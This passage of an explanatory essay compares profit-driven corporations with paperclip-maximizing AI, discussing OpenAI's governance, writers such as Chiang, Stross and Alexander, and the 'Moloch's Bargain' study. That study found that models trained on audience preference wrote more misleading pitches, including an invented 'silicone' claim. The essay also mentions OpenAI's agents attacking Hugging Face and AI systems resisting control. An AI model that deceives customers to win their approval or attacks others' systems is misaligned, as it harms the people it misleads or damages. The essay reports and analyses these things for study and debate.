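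That account fits the events of 2023 well. The restructuring probably made the problem worse, because lifting the caps gave the same people more to gain from very large profits. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared OpenAI with Google and Anthropic, which have quite different legal structures, and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. But Kolter's two delays are evidence against the strongest version of this view, that the Foundation's powers exist only on paper.

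In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his colleague Idan Reiter worry that directors with a mission may do too much. The paper starts with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. This worked for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended,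 which the paper calls "double trouble".

Fried and Reiter see the same result at OpenAI, where the firing nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. The comparison is weaker for OpenAI. Investors who kept their stakes did extremely well, since the company's reported value rose more than fivefold in the next two years. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, so he might have left anyway. And we can't learn much from two cases about how often such boards fail, especially when one of the boards worked for twenty years.

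Their argument also assumes that the Foundation has real control. Fried and Reiter think the restructuring did little to reduce the danger to investors, because the Foundation still appoints every director and can block a release. The critics who fear amoral drift mostly accept that these powers exist but doubt that the directors will use them. So far the critics have the better case, because an overzealous board would probably have intervened more often. The committee's only known interventions are two delays, which met no resistance, and the company kept testing models that had already crashed one of its servers.

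Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, where a trust with a public mission appoints directors but a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and admit that it makes the trust less able to protect the public. They warn regulators not to expect many companies to install mission directors voluntarily, or to expect much from one or two that do, because rivals without such directors will rush to take any business those companies turn down.

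## Is a profit-maximizing corporation like a paperclip maximizer?

The fear that commercial pressure will wear away OpenAI's safeguards treats the pursuit of profit as a force that no single person controls. The same idea lies behind the comparison between companies and paperclip maximizers. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company pursues profit, a proxy objective that leaves out much of what people care about.
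2. Profit buys staff, equipment and influence, which help the company make more profit.
3. Anyone who tries to stop the company threatens its profit, so it has a reason to resist them or win them over.
4. A company can therefore do great harm that nobody in it intends, and it becomes harder to stop as it grows.

Each of the three premises is true of some companies some of the time. Bostrom's imagined machine always fits all three fully, so the comparison holds only to the extent that real companies fit them too.

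Other writers had made this argument years before Levine's columns on OpenAI. Levine added the example of OpenAI's board, which was supposed to restrain both a potentially uncontrollable machine and the investors paying for it. He also recognized that the board's legal control meant little without the staff's support.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang opened his December 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that might destroy civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they were used to companies that behave the same way, such as startups that aim to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors.

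Chiang wrote that these machines and companies both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run a company have this ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk that same month, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Companies have different stated goals, such as making beer or selling life insurance, but they all need revenue. Without it they go bankrupt or a bigger company buys them. Stross therefore treated making money as an instrumental goal, as necessary to a company as breathing is to a mammal. This version fits OpenAI well, which put its mission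 first but still depended on investors' money.

Stross also described how companies escape control. Governments that regulate a complicated industry need officials who understand it, and most of those people come from the industry. His example was Ajit Pai, the head of the US telecommunications regulator, who had been a lawyer for Verizon and had just voted to eliminate the net neutrality rules. In other cases the rules come too late. When the European Union made websites warn visitors about cookies in 2011, many sites already had other ways to track visitors.

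Stross's biggest example was the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. He blamed this "ecosystem" for about 1.25 million road deaths a year. But he also credited regulation with giving cars seat belts and crumple zones. This counts against the argument's conclusion, because governments forced carmakers to make safer cars even though the companies had grown enormously since the 1930s.

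Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argued in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023) that the people in charge of companies often fail to restrain them because executives and directors are paid in stock options, which give them the same incentive as the company they supervise. He cited Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit warnings to doctors about its opioid OxyContin. The company eventually faced consequences, but much of the damage had already happened. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published an article in 2020 that compared energy companies to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, but also predicted that companies that harm others for the sake of their share price will eventually face lawsuits.

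### Is the fear of AI really a fear of capitalism?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepts that companies and superintelligent machines are alike in an important way because both are optimizers, systems that push relentlessly toward some outcome. Evolution, which favors reproductive success, and politics, which favors whatever wins elections, are optimizers too. An optimizer can contain knowledge that it doesn't act on. The people at Facebook know that users enjoy seeing their friends offline, Alexander wrote, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it.

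Alexander objected to Chiang's conclusion from the likeness. Chiang allowed that people who warned about AI were probably sincere, but said of their fears, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat." He thought billionaires expected a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing because they behaved that way. Alexander called this an accusation of projection, which means unconsciously attributing your own traits to someone else.

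A resemblance between two things can't show that one of them will never exist. Alexander pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also showed how easily anyone can invent a story about projection, such as that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked so closely together. In his own practice, he avoids such interpretations unless he knows a patient very well. A therapist might hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she hates them herself, and later find out that the husband has been abusing them.

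Chiang's account of where the worry came from is also wrong, according to Slate Star Codex. Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, whom Alexander believed to be living in Chicago at the time, developed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. Even if the worry had begun in Silicon Valley, it could still be right. Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, which is real regardless of how terribly some people in Hollywood have behaved.

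Alexander is right that, logically, Chiang's comparison gives no reason to dismiss the danger of AI. His reply doesn't show that AI is dangerous, but he wasn't trying to show that.

Most of Chiang's essay doesn't depend on his dismissal of the danger from superintelligent AI. He wanted companies to rethink how they practice capitalism and the public to worry about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Both recommendations are about how companies behave, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligent machine. He needs the dismissal only to rank the danger from corporations above the danger from AI, as he did when he wrote that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division.

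He had two other arguments for that ranking. The first was that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, weren't useful in the physical world. That was reasonable in 2017, but an AI can do damage without a body, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The second was that a machine smarter than any human ought to see that covering the planet in strawberry fields is a bad idea. But by Chiang's own account of companies, recognizing harm isn't enough to stop it. Employees can see the harm, and the company continues because nothing rewards it for stopping.

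Chiang's later remarks need less support. In 2021 he told an interviewer that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", according to The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About*. Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes a New Yorker essay in which he asked how to prevent AI from helping corporations do harm. People can share that concern even if they disagree about superintelligence.

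### Does a company that maximizes its share price serve its shareholders?

The engineer Eric Drexler, who writes about AI, has pointed out that raising the value of a share isn't the same as benefiting the shareholder. His point challenges an argument often made for profit as a target, that it at least serves the company's owners. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe. It can also make customers dependent on it and exploit them, and some of those customers may own its stock.

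A profit-maximizing corporation can even destroy other property that its shareholders own. Suppose firm A gains 10 by destroying 30 of firm B's value. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of firm A and a fraction *b* of firm B gains 10*a* − 30*b*, which is positive only if *a* is more than three times *b*. Someone with 1 percent of each firm loses 0.2, but firm A's chief executive, who has 1 percent of A and none of B, gains 0.1 and goes ahead. The executive's stock options reward this decision, even though it loses money for the many people who own both firms through a pension fund.

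But serving these investors better wouldn't always serve the public. Suppose firm A takes firm B's business by cutting prices, which saves customers 25 and loses the investors 20 in total. People as a whole are better off by 5, but a manager loyal to investors in both firms would have kept prices high. Share value and shareholder value are both proxies for what people want, and they fail in different cases.

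### What holds companies back, and will it last?

A company depends on people who can refuse its orders or leave. OpenAI's employees showed how strong this check can be in 2023, although they used it against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. No board could persuade its staff to turn the whole earth, themselves included, into paperclips. But employees are a much weaker check on harm that happens slowly or to strangers, as when Purdue found enough people to sell OxyContin.

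AI could remove this check almost entirely. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program, and an automated fund buys the shares. Each replacement makes business sense but removes somebody who wanted something besides profit. Developers could train AI workers to refuse harmful orders, but employers who found those refusals expensive would look for a more obedient model.

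Companies also think at human speed, and they are less clever than their size suggests. AISafety.info considers them superintelligent only in a limited sense. A thousand engineers can design an airliner that no single engineer could, because they can divide the work. Extra people help much less when the task is to find one good idea. If people's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 ideas will score about 125 and the best of 1,000 only about 132. Someone in charge then has to recognize which one is best. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of people from around the world who voted on their moves over the internet.

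This slowness gives governments the time they need to react. Stross noted that Uber had been in business for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. A company whose software made decisions in minutes could change its business many times before a court heard the first complaint. Regulators can use AI too, but people would still need time for hearings and votes.

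Unlike Bostrom's imagined machine, even the largest company has competitors, customers who can stop paying and governments that can seize its property. Prosecutors can also charge executives personally, which gives them a reason to refuse to commit crimes that would profit the company. Competitors take business from firms that overcharge, but also from firms that spend money on caution.

Alexander thought automation would make the law harder to enforce. He imagined a ride-hailing service with no staff that paid people in bitcoin for its computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running. Ordering a superintelligent company to obey local rules would in effect challenge it to find loopholes. He concluded that the political problem of regulating companies would become the scientific problem of aligning AI, which he considered very bad news. He may have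 underestimated how much power governments would keep, since the cars would still need roads and the computers electricity.

Alexander was less worried that companies would stop needing human customers. Two automated firms could in theory sell each other steel and mining robots forever. He thought this would happen only by accident, because the first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and people ultimately own the shares. But small errors could build up along the chain. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers preserved 99 percent of the previous layer's aim, only about 37 percent of the original aim would remain.

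Finally, Stross conceded that real companies, unlike the imagined machine, pursue several goals at once: their stated goal, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Economists count an executive's private wishes among the agency costs that owners would like to reduce. These wishes also keep a company from being a true maximizer, because an executive who wants a quiet life or a good reputation won't pursue every possible dollar of profit.

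Software could remove that slack. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that boards will hand over power as computers become more capable of running corporations. The result would depend on the computers' goals. O'Reilly wanted developers to train AI on several conflicting goals, with profit like gas in a car, necessary for the trip but not the reason for it. A company could just as easily tell its software to maximize profit. If the training went wrong, the software might pursue a goal that neither the owners nor the public wanted, which would bring the agency problem back in a new form.

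### What does training for sales do to a language model?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when AI takes over the job of writing sales pitches and learns from its customers' choices. They used two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers commented on them and chose the one they preferred. Another AI model played the customers, using a different personal profile for each.

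El and Zou then trained the seller in one of two ways. The simpler method rewarded it for writing pitches like the ones most customers chose. The other method also taught it to predict the customers' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and had a third AI model check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. They ran similar experiments with candidates' campaign statements and social media posts about news events.

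The table shows their results for the method that used comments. A 50 percent win rate would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
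| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The sales results are weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The simulated customers only chose between two pitches and never decided whether to buy anything, so the 6.3 percent doesn't measure growth in sales. It also comes from the simpler training method, which raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. The 14 percent is the rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent in their table. If the model wrote one pitch for each test product, it wrote about 23 misleading pitches before training and 27 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

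Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence. Their rate of disinformation nearly tripled, and they gained the most popularity. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

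One of the pitches shows how the dishonesty can arise. The product description for a sports watch case didn't mention the material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After training, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded whatever customers preferred, and customers couldn't check the claims. This supports the comparison's first premise, that pursuing a proxy can produce harm nobody asked for. The experiment doesn't test the other two premises, because the models had no opportunity to acquire resources or resist control.

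It also doesn't measure how honest companies are. A real customer can return a watch case that turns out to be plastic or leave a bad review, and American law prohibits deceptive sales claims. A real company also has employees who might correct the pitch before customers see it. A company that let a model write its advertising and judged the model only by sales would rely on those customers and employees to catch the false claims.
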